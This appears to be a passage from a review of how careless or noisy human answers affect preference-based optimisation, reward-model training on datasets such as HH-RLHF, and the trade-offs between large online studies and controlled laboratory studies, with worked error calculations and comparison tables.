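The timing of mistakes matters as much as their number. A wrong answer at the first step removes the half of the range that contains the best photo, and no later answer can restore it. By the fifth step, a wrong answer can shift the result by at most a sixteenth of the range.

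Bayesian optimisation tolerates inattentive answers better because it never permanently rules out a region. After a careless click, some uncertainty remains about the region around the losing photo, so the optimiser may return to it later, although a session of 20 queries may end first. Ou and colleagues note that preferential optimisers can handle noisy input but need many more iterations, which is a burden when a person has to answer each query.

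Collecting each batch of answers from many people limits the harm one careless person can do. That person contributes only a small share of the data, and the optimiser updates only after receiving the whole batch. In the hotel study, a participant who paid no attention would have supplied 5% of a batch. This protection depends on people making different mistakes. If the page layout makes everyone favour the left photo, a larger batch won't correct the error.

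Adaptive collection also makes studies harder to check. Banerjee (2026) points out in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* that rerunning an adaptive procedure with new people can produce different comparisons, and argues that nobody can then reproduce or audit the conclusions. Banerjee develops an algorithm designed to make the same comparisons in each run while still learning which options are best.

### What duelling-bandit theory guarantees

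A duelling bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and the only feedback is which one won. Researchers measure the algorithm's regret, the total amount by which the options it showed fell short of the best one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the algorithm is learning, since its average regret per round shrinks.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, studied what happens when an adversary sees each answer and may flip it. With T rounds, d numbers describing each option and C flipped answers, the regret of their algorithm grows roughly in proportion to:

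d√T + dC

They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. The first part is the loss from learning that occurs even when no answers are flipped. The second grows with every flipped answer, so the flips add little as long as there are no more than about √T of them, which is 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, or 1%. A lapse rate of 20% would flip about 1,000.

This comparison overstates the harm done by distracted people. The adversary can choose to flip the answers that matter most, whereas someone watching television makes mistakes at random, and the better option still wins most of the time. The theory applies to deliberate sabotage, or to a bias that happens to affect the most influential queries.

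The algorithm gives less weight to answers about comparisons where its estimates are most uncertain, which tend to be the early ones, because a false answer there can do the most damage. The researcher also has to set in advance how many flipped answers the algorithm should tolerate. If the real number is higher, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to learn anything.

In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked whether learning gets easier if people make large errors at first and smaller ones as they gain experience. In their model, the error in round t can shift the difference in utility by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the limit in round 100 is a tenth of the limit in round 1.

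Cheng and colleagues proved that regret must grow at least as fast as √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. Errors that fade quickly, with ρ at or below 0.5, need not change the growth rate. Errors that fade more slowly do change it, and the bound then matches earlier ones for errors that never fade. Cheng and colleagues call this match only a hint that fading errors are no easier to handle, because the earlier results concern somewhat different problems. Their assumption that errors fade suits people who are getting to know their own taste. Boredom would instead produce more errors towards the end, when fewer queries remain for them to affect.

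### Simulated people in the loop

Random choices can even help an optimiser if they decide only what to try next. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024) compared standard Bayesian optimisation with a method that includes an expert's choices. At each step, the optimiser proposed several promising and clearly different experiments, usually four. A simulated expert picked one, and the program measured the result. The comparison used mathematical test functions, with measurement noise of up to 10% of each function's range.

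On two-dimensional functions without noise, the expert had to pick the best experiment 75% of the time to beat the standard optimiser. With 5% noise, an expert who chose at random did as well as the standard optimiser, and with 10% noise the random expert did better. Random choice also matched or beat the standard optimiser in tests with two, five and ten dimensions. An expert who always picked the worst experiment generally made the slowest progress.

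Despite these results, random preference answers can still do harm in the photo loop, because the choice there is itself the measurement. A careless click puts false information into the model. In the experiments behind these results, the expert's choice affected where the optimiser sampled, but the measurement that followed was the same whoever had chosen. A careless choice used up one experiment and may have led the optimiser to explore a useful region.

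One of the six engineering students who later tried the system said they deliberately picked an experiment that would probably fail so that the program would stop recommending it. This worked because the program measured the failure. A preferential optimiser would have counted the click as approval and suggested similar experiments.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark that tested the effect of false preference answers. Simulated teachers compared clips of virtual robots walking or handling objects. The robot learned from their choices, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips, so errors could spread as they do in the photo loop. One teacher was perfect, one flipped 10% of its answers, and one followed the Bradley-Terry model. Others skipped unhelpful pairs, declared ties, or gave more weight to the end of a clip.

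The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct answers but often did poorly with a teacher that flipped 10% of its answers or one that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Treating every choice as only 95% certain brought marginal gains. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers who could skip a pair or declare a tie were more useful than a teacher who always gave a perfect answer. This supports offering an "I don't know" button, as Ou and colleagues did, since a forced choice between two equally bad options adds little information.

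### Wrong labels in AI training

Datasets for training chatbots are much larger than a photo session, so they can absorb more random error, but they also seem to contain a lot of it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are noisy. If these were all random flips, the dataset would carry about as much information on close pairs as 16,000 clean comparisons. Part of the 39% is probably honest disagreement, because the paper notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more of it.

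Agreement between annotators suggests a lower rate. Banerjee cites a 2022 study in which annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, each would have been wrong about 16% of the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs of responses by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model was still more than 61% accurate with 30% of the labels reversed, and fell to chance only when 50% were reversed.

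The reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, was much more sensitive than accuracy. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu takes this as a sign that accuracy hides the damage. But some of the fall is the same compression that lapses cause in the Bradley-Terry model, where flipping 16% of answers reduces a preference strength from 3 to 1.4 without changing which response is better.

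Other measurements show that the errors did damage the reward models. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preference on 11% of pairs. Wu also generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had the corrupted models pick the best, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The advantage over choosing at random shrank as more labels were reversed, and it disappeared at 50%. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like improvement.

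It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the large-margin labels were reversed and on 40% when the small-margin labels were.

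This is surprising, because in the Bradley-Terry model a wrong answer about a clear pair has a larger effect than one about a close pair. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. Distraction would not produce this pattern of errors, because people who click at random on close pairs reverse only half of the labels, while Wu reversed all of them. The experiment is a better guide to the effect of a consistent bias on close pairs, such as always choosing the longer response when unsure.

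People may not catch wrong labels even when they have a chance to. In another part of the study, 50 Prolific participants chose between chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Asking for an explanation is therefore a weak safeguard against a misclick.

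Random errors can do more harm than systematic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that systematic errors in how raters used the scale made no meaningful difference. A rater who calls every slight preference a strong one still puts the responses in the right order. Random errors did more harm as they increased, but a model trained with 25% of its labels corrupted was still competitive with one trained on the original data.

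Models seem to lose information about the strength of preferences more easily than information about choices. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of them. The model estimated preference strength less accurately, but predicted choices almost as accurately as before, even at 50%, where the labels contain no information. A developer who checks only the predicted choices would not notice that the strength labels were useless.

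Errors do more harm when models are trained on questions with a definite answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded language models for matching reference answers, some of which were wrong. It found no safe level of error, and measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, models trained with existing remedies were still 3.1% to 7.3% behind an ordinary model trained on clean data. Errors probably do more harm here because a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, whereas careless annotators make different mistakes.

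Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a flip rate ε, the method replaces the usual training penalty with:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

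On average, this correction removes the effect of the flips. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information. The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%, well below the 39% estimated for HH-RLHF. At 39%, the two weights would be about 2.8 and 1.8, so the correction would subtract one large number from another and amplify chance differences between answers.

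The correction also changes the penalty for a careless answer differently from a lapse term. When a careless answer contradicts a preference of strength 5, the ordinary penalty is 5.0. With ε = 5%, which matches a lapse rate of 10%, the correction raises that penalty to 5.3, while the lapse model reduces it to 2.9. The correction relies on many other answers to balance the careless one, so it suits a dataset of 300,000 comparisons much better than a session of 20.

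## When is a large online study better than a controlled one?

A large online study is usually better when researchers want to know which option people prefer and the differences are easy to see or hear. A controlled study is better when they need an exact score or time, or when the room and equipment affect what people perceive. Adding participants reduces random error but not errors that most participants share. Laboratory studies can introduce shared errors too, for instance by testing only students, or by testing a product in silence when people will use it in noisy places.

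### The same preference test in three places

In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020), Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues gave the same test to 24 people in a laboratory, 24 on Prolific and 24 on MTurk. Participants watched pairs of ten-second videos of an animated figure gesturing as it spoke. They chose the video with the more human-like movements or said that the two were equal. Each person judged 15 pairs and completed six attention checks. In four of the checks, a written or spoken message told them to report the video as broken. In the other two, the videos were identical, so the right answer was "equal".

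The groups' preferences did not differ significantly. Participants agreed with each other, and with themselves, about equally well in all three settings. Everyone online passed all four checks that contained an instruction, while three people in the laboratory missed one. The checks with identical videos were harder, and 32 of the 72 participants got at least one wrong, again with no significant difference between groups. Average time per pair was also similar, but varied more on MTurk.

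With 24 people per group, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference in preferences. Jonell and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.95 but don't say for what size of difference. If there were no ties and all 360 choices in each group were independent, two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points, such as 60% against 50%, for an 80% chance of a significant result. Choices by the same person are not fully independent, so the difference needed is probably larger. The study makes a large gap between online and laboratory preferences unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gap of five points.

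The online participants were also unusually well paid, at about $28 an hour, and the MTurk workers had each completed at least 10,000 tasks. In an earlier MTurk study of similar videos, which paid $9 an hour, 79% of participants dropped out or failed most of the attention checks. Those checks used distorted sound or pictures and gave no explicit instruction, so some careful people may not have realised they should report a problem. Because both the pay and the checks changed, Jonell and colleagues cannot tell which made the difference.

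### Agreement on the winner and agreement on the score

Online and laboratory studies can lead to the same conclusion about which design is better even when their measurements differ. *Crowdsourcing Performance Evaluations of User Interfaces* (Komarov, Reinecke and Gajos, 2013) reports three experiments, each run with 10 to 14 people in a laboratory and about 100 on MTurk. One compared menus with and without a section for recently used items, another compared toolbars that predicted the next item with lower or higher accuracy, and the third compared an ordinary cursor with one that expands to reach the nearest target.

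| Designs compared | Average times in the laboratory | Average times on MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary menu, menu with recent items | 1,400 and 1,280 ms | 1,375 and 1,252 ms |
| Less accurate toolbar, more accurate toolbar | 1,784 and 1,548 ms | 2,112 and 1,774 ms |
| Ordinary cursor, expanding cursor | 1,119 and 909 ms | 1,417 and 1,205 ms |

In each experiment, the same design performed best both in the laboratory and online. In the cursor experiment, MTurk workers took almost 300 milliseconds longer than laboratory participants with either cursor, but the expanding cursor saved 210 milliseconds in the laboratory and 212 online.

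Much of the difference in absolute times came from who took part and what equipment they used. After Komarov and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, pointing device and, in the cursor experiment, computer speed, the two settings differed by only 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. When they repeated the toolbar experiment on a weekday morning instead of in the evening, the median age of the MTurk workers rose from 32 to 43, and more of them used a touchpad. Average performance changed considerably, but the change became negligible after the same kind of adjustment. An average time from a crowd platform may therefore depend on the hour the researcher posts the study.

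Running a study online instead of in a laboratory can also change which option performs better. *Differences in Crowdsourced vs. Lab-based Mobile and Desktop Input Performance Data* (Findlater, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compared mice with touchscreen tablets on four simple tasks, such as pointing and dragging, using 30 people in a laboratory and 202 on MTurk. The touchscreen was about a quarter faster in both settings. In the laboratory, people made fewer errors with the touchscreen than with the mouse (3.0% against 4.9%), but online they made more (6.4% against 4.5%).

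The study's design may explain part of this reversal. Everyone in the laboratory used both devices, whereas each MTurk worker used only one, so the online comparison was between different people. The reversal also appears only in the average of the four tasks, not in pointing alone, where the touchscreen produced more errors in both settings. Still, when Findlater and colleagues compared people of similar age who had so far used only one device, the online group was faster (801 milliseconds against 965) and made almost twice as many errors. Workers on fixed pay have a reason to hurry, and hurrying may reduce accuracy more on one device than on another.

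Laboratory and online scores can also agree closely when the two groups are similar. In *Individual differences in online research*, McConnell, Hintz and Meyer (2024) gave 15 tests of language, memory and reasoning to 149 young Dutch adults in a laboratory and 515 online. Their statistical model showed no clear difference between the groups on any test. In picture vocabulary, for example, the averages were 176.1 in the laboratory and 176.8 online.

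The largest gap was in spelling, where the online group scored 0.63 and the laboratory group 0.59, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Online participants can look up spellings, and McConnell and colleagues warn about such outside help. They cite a study in which 10% of online participants, but nobody questioned face to face, correctly gave the number of countries in Africa. The laboratory group did slightly better on hard reasoning puzzles, where motivation may matter more.

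Home and laboratory results can agree on average but differ widely for individuals. *Assessing the reliability of web-based measurements of visual function* (Leadbeater, McGraw and Ledgeway, 2023) measured the smallest tilt that people could detect in a striped pattern. Eighteen people did the test both at home and in a laboratory. In both places, all of them detected smaller tilts in horizontal and vertical stripes than in diagonal ones. The laboratory results averaged 1.05 times the home results in one version of the test and 1.00 times in the other, but for individual measurements in the first version the ratio ranged from about 0.63 to 1.76. A researcher could safely use the home test to compare types of stripes, but a single person's result might be off by half. This matters for an optimiser that fits a design to one person, because it can't average out that person's errors against other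 people's.

### Bias and sample size

Statisticians split the error of an average into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same no matter how many people participate, such as the effect of dim screens on brightness ratings. Variance measures how much individual results differ, and n is the number of people. Doubling n halves the random part of the error, which is the variance divided by n.

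Suppose 40 people rate a design in a laboratory, with no bias and a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error of their average rating is 1/40, or 0.025, and the typical error is the square root of that, 0.16. Another 400 people rate the design online, where distraction and different screens raise the standard deviation to 1.3. Without bias, the mean squared error of their average is 1.69/400, or about 0.004, and the typical error is 0.07. The online study is more accurate as long as its squared bias is below 0.025 − 0.004, which means a bias below about 0.14.

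| Online bias | Typical error with 400 people | Typical error with 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Recruiting 4,000 people instead of 400 raises the bias the online study can tolerate only from 0.14 to 0.16. With a bias of 0.2, an online study of any size is no more accurate than an unbiased laboratory study with 25 people. It can also be more misleading because its margin of error is narrow. With 400 people and a bias of 0.2, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true value only 13% of the time. With 4,000 people, it almost never does.

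The standard deviation of 1.3 is too high for some tasks. In the Dutch comparison, scores varied more online on 11 of the 15 tests, but usually by 10% or less. Average scores also differed between the two settings, by less than 0.15 standard deviations on 12 of the tests and by about 0.2 to 0.25 on the other three. Chance alone would produce gaps of around 0.09 with groups of that size, so the true biases may be smaller, but they are still close enough to 0.14 that a researcher can't assume the larger study is more accurate.

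Comparing two designs is easier than measuring one, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Random clicks, on average, only shrink the difference between them. Suppose that design A is better than design B by 0.2, that 20% of online answers are random, and that the standard deviation of each person's difference between the designs is 1 in the laboratory and 1.3 online. The online study will find an average difference of about 0.16. With 400 people, it will pick the better design 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a laboratory study of 40 people.

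If the true difference is 1, random clicks reduce the online estimate to 0.8. The laboratory study is then more accurate, with a typical error of 0.16 against 0.21 online, but both studies almost always identify the right design. The online study is therefore the better way to choose a design in either case, but the laboratory study is better for measuring the size of a large advantage.

### When the laboratory is biased

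The calculation used a bias of zero for the laboratory, which is often wrong because laboratory participants tend to be young and educated. Across the three interface experiments, only 2 of the 35 people analysed in the laboratory were over 40, compared with 52 of the 283 on MTurk. If half of a product's users are over 40 and rate it 0.5 lower than younger people do, a laboratory study that includes only younger people will overestimate the average rating by 0.25. With 40 participants, the laboratory study's typical error rises from 0.16 to 0.30. An online study of 400 people whose ages match the users' has a smaller error even with a bias of 0.28.

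Woods and colleagues add that experimenters may unintentionally hint at the answer they hope for, and that students taking part for course credit are less attentive towards the end of term. Online participants also differ from the general population. They are more confident with computers, for example, but usually cover a wider range of ages.

A laboratory study can also give the wrong answer to a practical question. Findlater and colleagues gave 98 MTurk workers no instructions about how to hold their tablets, and only 12 laid them flat. In the laboratory, every tablet lay flat on a desk. The error rate was 6.8% at home and 3.0% in the laboratory. The home rate overstates the errors people make when touching a target under good conditions, but the laboratory rate may understate by more than half the errors customers will make on the sofa.

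Results collected at home aren't necessarily more realistic, because someone paid to finish a study may hurry more than someone using a tablet for pleasure. Findlater and colleagues say they cannot tell which of their groups was closer to everyday behaviour. The interruptions also need to match those where the product will be used. People who judge graphics for a self-driving car in their living rooms may hear a doorbell, but they don't have to watch the road. A realistic test of a product for noisy or busy places would take place there, or reproduce the typical interruptions in a laboratory so that every design is tested with the same ones.

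### Supervision by video

Researchers can supervise people at home by video. Leong and colleagues tested this with 44 young adults in Singapore and compared them with 41 who came to a laboratory. An experimenter met each home participant online, helped install the software, and used a checklist to reduce noise and interruptions. The experimenter then stayed on the call for three and a half hours of memory, learning and attention tests.

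All 44 home participants finished. They missed about as many trials as the laboratory group, for example 1.0% against 0.7% in a card-sorting task. The researchers found no significant overall differences in missed trials, excluded trials or response times. But in a learning task where the right choice changed partway through, the home group averaged 1.01 seconds per answer and the laboratory group 0.90. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, though it was the most noticeable of six such comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

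The study had no unsupervised home group, so we can't tell how much supervision contributed to the good result. Participants might have concentrated without it. Supervision also removes much of the advantage of working online, because each home participant needed four hours of an experimenter's time, including half an hour of preparation, compared with three and a half hours in the laboratory. Supervising people at home makes sense when they live far away, have a rare condition, or are doing a task complicated enough that they will have questions. It would be far too expensive for a ten-minute photo study with 400 people.

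### Testing the room and the equipment

Researchers who study speech quality have a standard procedure for working with crowds, called P.808, from the International Telecommunication Union. People listen to short recordings and rate how good they sound. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, describe how the sessions work:

1. New participants answer questions about their hearing and write down words spoken over noise. They also take a test of whether their equipment reproduces high frequencies.
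2. A set-up check covers the volume and the room. Participants write down digits that they hear alternately in the left and right ear, and pick the better of two recordings that differ only slightly. They repeat this check at fixed intervals.
3. They practise on recordings that range from very poor to very good.
4. They rate the actual recordings, mixed with some of known quality and some in which a voice tells them which answer to select.

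Afterwards, the researchers discard unreliable ratings and collect new ones until each recording has at least eight reliable ones. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) provides free software for this procedure and cites an earlier study that found it valid and reliable.

Researchers can test a listener's room remotely by asking the listener to compare two similar recordings. Naderi and Möller (2020), in *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test*, first measured in a laboratory how much noise they had to add to a recording before people reliably heard that it was worse. The 19 people they analysed needed a difference of 9.9 decibels in a silent room and 11.3 decibels with street noise at 50 decibels, the loudest background that P.808 recommends. The equipment mattered more than the street noise. People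 needed 12.4 decibels with loudspeakers and 9.3 with their own headphones, which was no worse than with the laboratory's headphones.

Naderi and Möller then gave MTurk workers four such pairs before they rated 12 kinds of damaged speech. To pass the strictest version, workers had to hear a difference of 6 decibels in at least three pairs. The average ratings of those who passed correlated with laboratory ratings at 0.98, compared with 0.92 for those who failed. The typical error was 0.30 rating points for those who passed and 0.48 for those who failed. The workers who failed rated noisy recordings higher than laboratory participants did, a bias that a larger crowd would not remove. Noise in the workers' own rooms probably hid the noise in the recordings.

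The benefit depended on where the researchers set the pass mark. They tried nine combinations of difficulty and required score, and the improvement was clear mainly with the strictest and most lenient ones. When the difference was 8 decibels and workers needed three of four correct answers, those who passed and those who failed agreed with the laboratory equally well. Requiring all four correct answers would have rejected more than 60% of submissions.

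Strict procedures can also become expensive when suitable participants are scarce. Sach and colleagues ran P.808 tests on MTurk in four languages. In the first stage, 82% of the English ratings passed the reliability checks, compared with 63% of the German, 41% of the Chinese and 29% of the Japanese. At those rates, getting eight usable ratings takes about 10 attempts in English and 28 in Japanese.

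Testing the room where people listen cannot correct an error that comes from the question they are asked. In the same study, one speech-cleaning program that generates new audio had the second-highest average rating of 13 systems, but it was the least accurate at reproducing the original speech sounds. Listeners heard only the cleaned recording, so they could not have known, online or in a laboratory, that the program had changed some of the sounds.

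A photo study could use a similar check by asking participants which of two nearly black squares is lighter. Someone whose screen was dim or in sunlight would fail, however carefully they looked. The researcher could then ask them to close the curtains or raise the brightness and try again. This is better than excluding them if the aim is to tailor a photo to that person.

### Asking for a quiet place

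The simplest option is to ask participants to find a quiet room. McConnell and colleagues cite an online study in which everyone agreed to take part without distractions, but only half later reported working in a quiet environment.

Instructions can still change behaviour. In the tablet study, 62 of 98 people laid the device flat when the researchers asked them to, compared with 12 of 98 without the instruction. The tablets' motion sensors recorded this, so the figures don't depend on participants' honesty. But the instruction made no significant difference to the error rate, which was 6.4% with it and 6.8% without. Posture was evidently not the main reason online participants made more errors than people in the laboratory.

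Asking participants to do something takes almost no effort and is worthwhile, but researchers should measure the result where possible. Specific requests are more useful. Leadbeater and colleagues, for example, asked people to sit 60 centimetres from the screen and suggested cutting a piece of string to that length. Similarly, "put your phone in another room" is easier to follow, and to ask about afterwards, than "avoid distractions".

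### Shorter sessions

Shortening a study gives people less time to get bored, but it may also leave too little data to recognise poor answers. Sasaki and Yamada also ran a short version of the online experiment with faint stripes described earlier. The long version's results were close to the laboratory's once the researchers excluded about half the participants. In the short version, 285 people did 56 trials each instead of 560, and about 7% failed the easy sums, almost the same share as in the long version.

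The short version gave worse results despite having more people. For stripes of medium width, its participants appeared to need between 9.5 and 16.4 percentage points more contrast than people in the laboratory (95% confidence interval). With so few trials per person, the researchers could not calculate individual results or remove those that made no sense, so they had to pool everyone who passed the sums.

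Lapses would explain at least part of the error. The researchers looked for the contrast at which people identified the tilt correctly 82% of the time. If 20% of answers are random and half of those are right by luck, the careful answers have to be 90% correct for the total to reach 82%. People need stronger contrast to reach 90%, so the group's eyesight looks worse than it is. Adding more people with the same lapse rate makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

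Lapses in attention matter less when researchers only want to know which photo people prefer. Short sessions are therefore a good choice when many people judge the same few options, but not when researchers need a reliable result for each person. As a compromise, researchers can split the work into several short sittings, but people can then drop out between them.

### A small laboratory sample alongside a large online one

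Researchers can measure the bias of a large online study by testing a few participants in a laboratory. Leadbeater and colleagues recommend having some participants do the test both online and in the laboratory, and Komarov and colleagues suggest a small laboratory check for any new type of online experiment.

Suppose 40 people take the test both online and in the laboratory, and 400 others take it only online. The average difference between the 40 people's two results estimates the online bias, which the researcher subtracts from the average of the 400. Whether this helps depends on how well people's online results predict their laboratory results. With the standard deviations from the earlier example and a correlation of 0.9, the typical error is 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the 40 laboratory results alone. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.18, which is worse than using the laboratory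 results alone.

Simple subtraction is worthwhile only if the correlation is above about 0.7. The tilt test was well above that, with reliability scores of 0.92 and 0.88 on a similar scale. But McConnell and colleagues describe another study in which 127 people took several cognitive tests in both settings, a week apart, and the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. A regression can handle weaker correlations by applying only part of the correction. At a correlation of 0.6, it would reduce the typical error to 0.13.

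The correction works only if the online setting affects both groups in the same way. A researcher can't learn from forty students with good laptops how much older participants' screens distort their ratings. The researcher should therefore invite people of different ages to the laboratory, ideally from the online sample, and ask half of them to do the laboratory session first, so that practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the setting.

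An optimisation study can use both settings. The online crowd can search through hundreds of designs and reject the poor ones, and a small laboratory group can then compare the winner with a sensible standard design. If 70% of people prefer the winner, a majority of 40 laboratory participants will choose it 99% of the time. If only 55% prefer it, a majority will choose it about 68% of the time, so the laboratory check is good at confirming large improvements but not small ones.

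Money and time also affect how many people a researcher can test in each setting. Findlater and colleagues paid participants $4 for online sessions and $15 for laboratory sessions, which were about twice as long. At those rates, testing 400 people online would cost $1,600 before platform fees. Testing 40 in the laboratory would cost $600 and take up to 40 hours of an experimenter's time. The online version also needs software that people can use without help. This took the researchers a substantial amount of time to build, but adding another hundred people is easy once it exists.

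### Which tasks suit which option

| Task | Suitable option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between clearly different photos or layouts | Large online study | Random errors average out, and the winner usually stays the same |
| Judging faint differences in colour or sound | Online with a test of the room and equipment, or a laboratory | Screens, headphones and noise can bias most answers in the same direction |
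| Comparing how fast people work with two designs | Online with random assignment, plus a small laboratory check | Delays that affect both designs equally cancel out |
| Measuring an exact time or ability | Laboratory, or a large online study with people tested in both settings | A shared delay or error does not cancel out |
| Following long or complicated instructions | Laboratory or supervision by video | Participants can ask questions |
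| Testing a product for noisy or busy places | The place where people will use it | A quiet room may hide problems that users will have |

Fitting a design to one person is hard to place in this table, because recruiting more people cannot make that person's answers more accurate. Someone choosing a phone wallpaper can do so at home on her own phone, where she will also see it. A mistake in fitting a hearing aid or an exoskeleton has more serious consequences, and an hour of supervision costs little compared with the device.

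A large online study is well suited to comparing chatbot responses when the question is which one people prefer. A quiet room would help annotators read long responses properly, but it would not give them the knowledge to judge which response is factually correct. To assess correctness, a developer would do better to spend the money on people who know the subject and have time to check.
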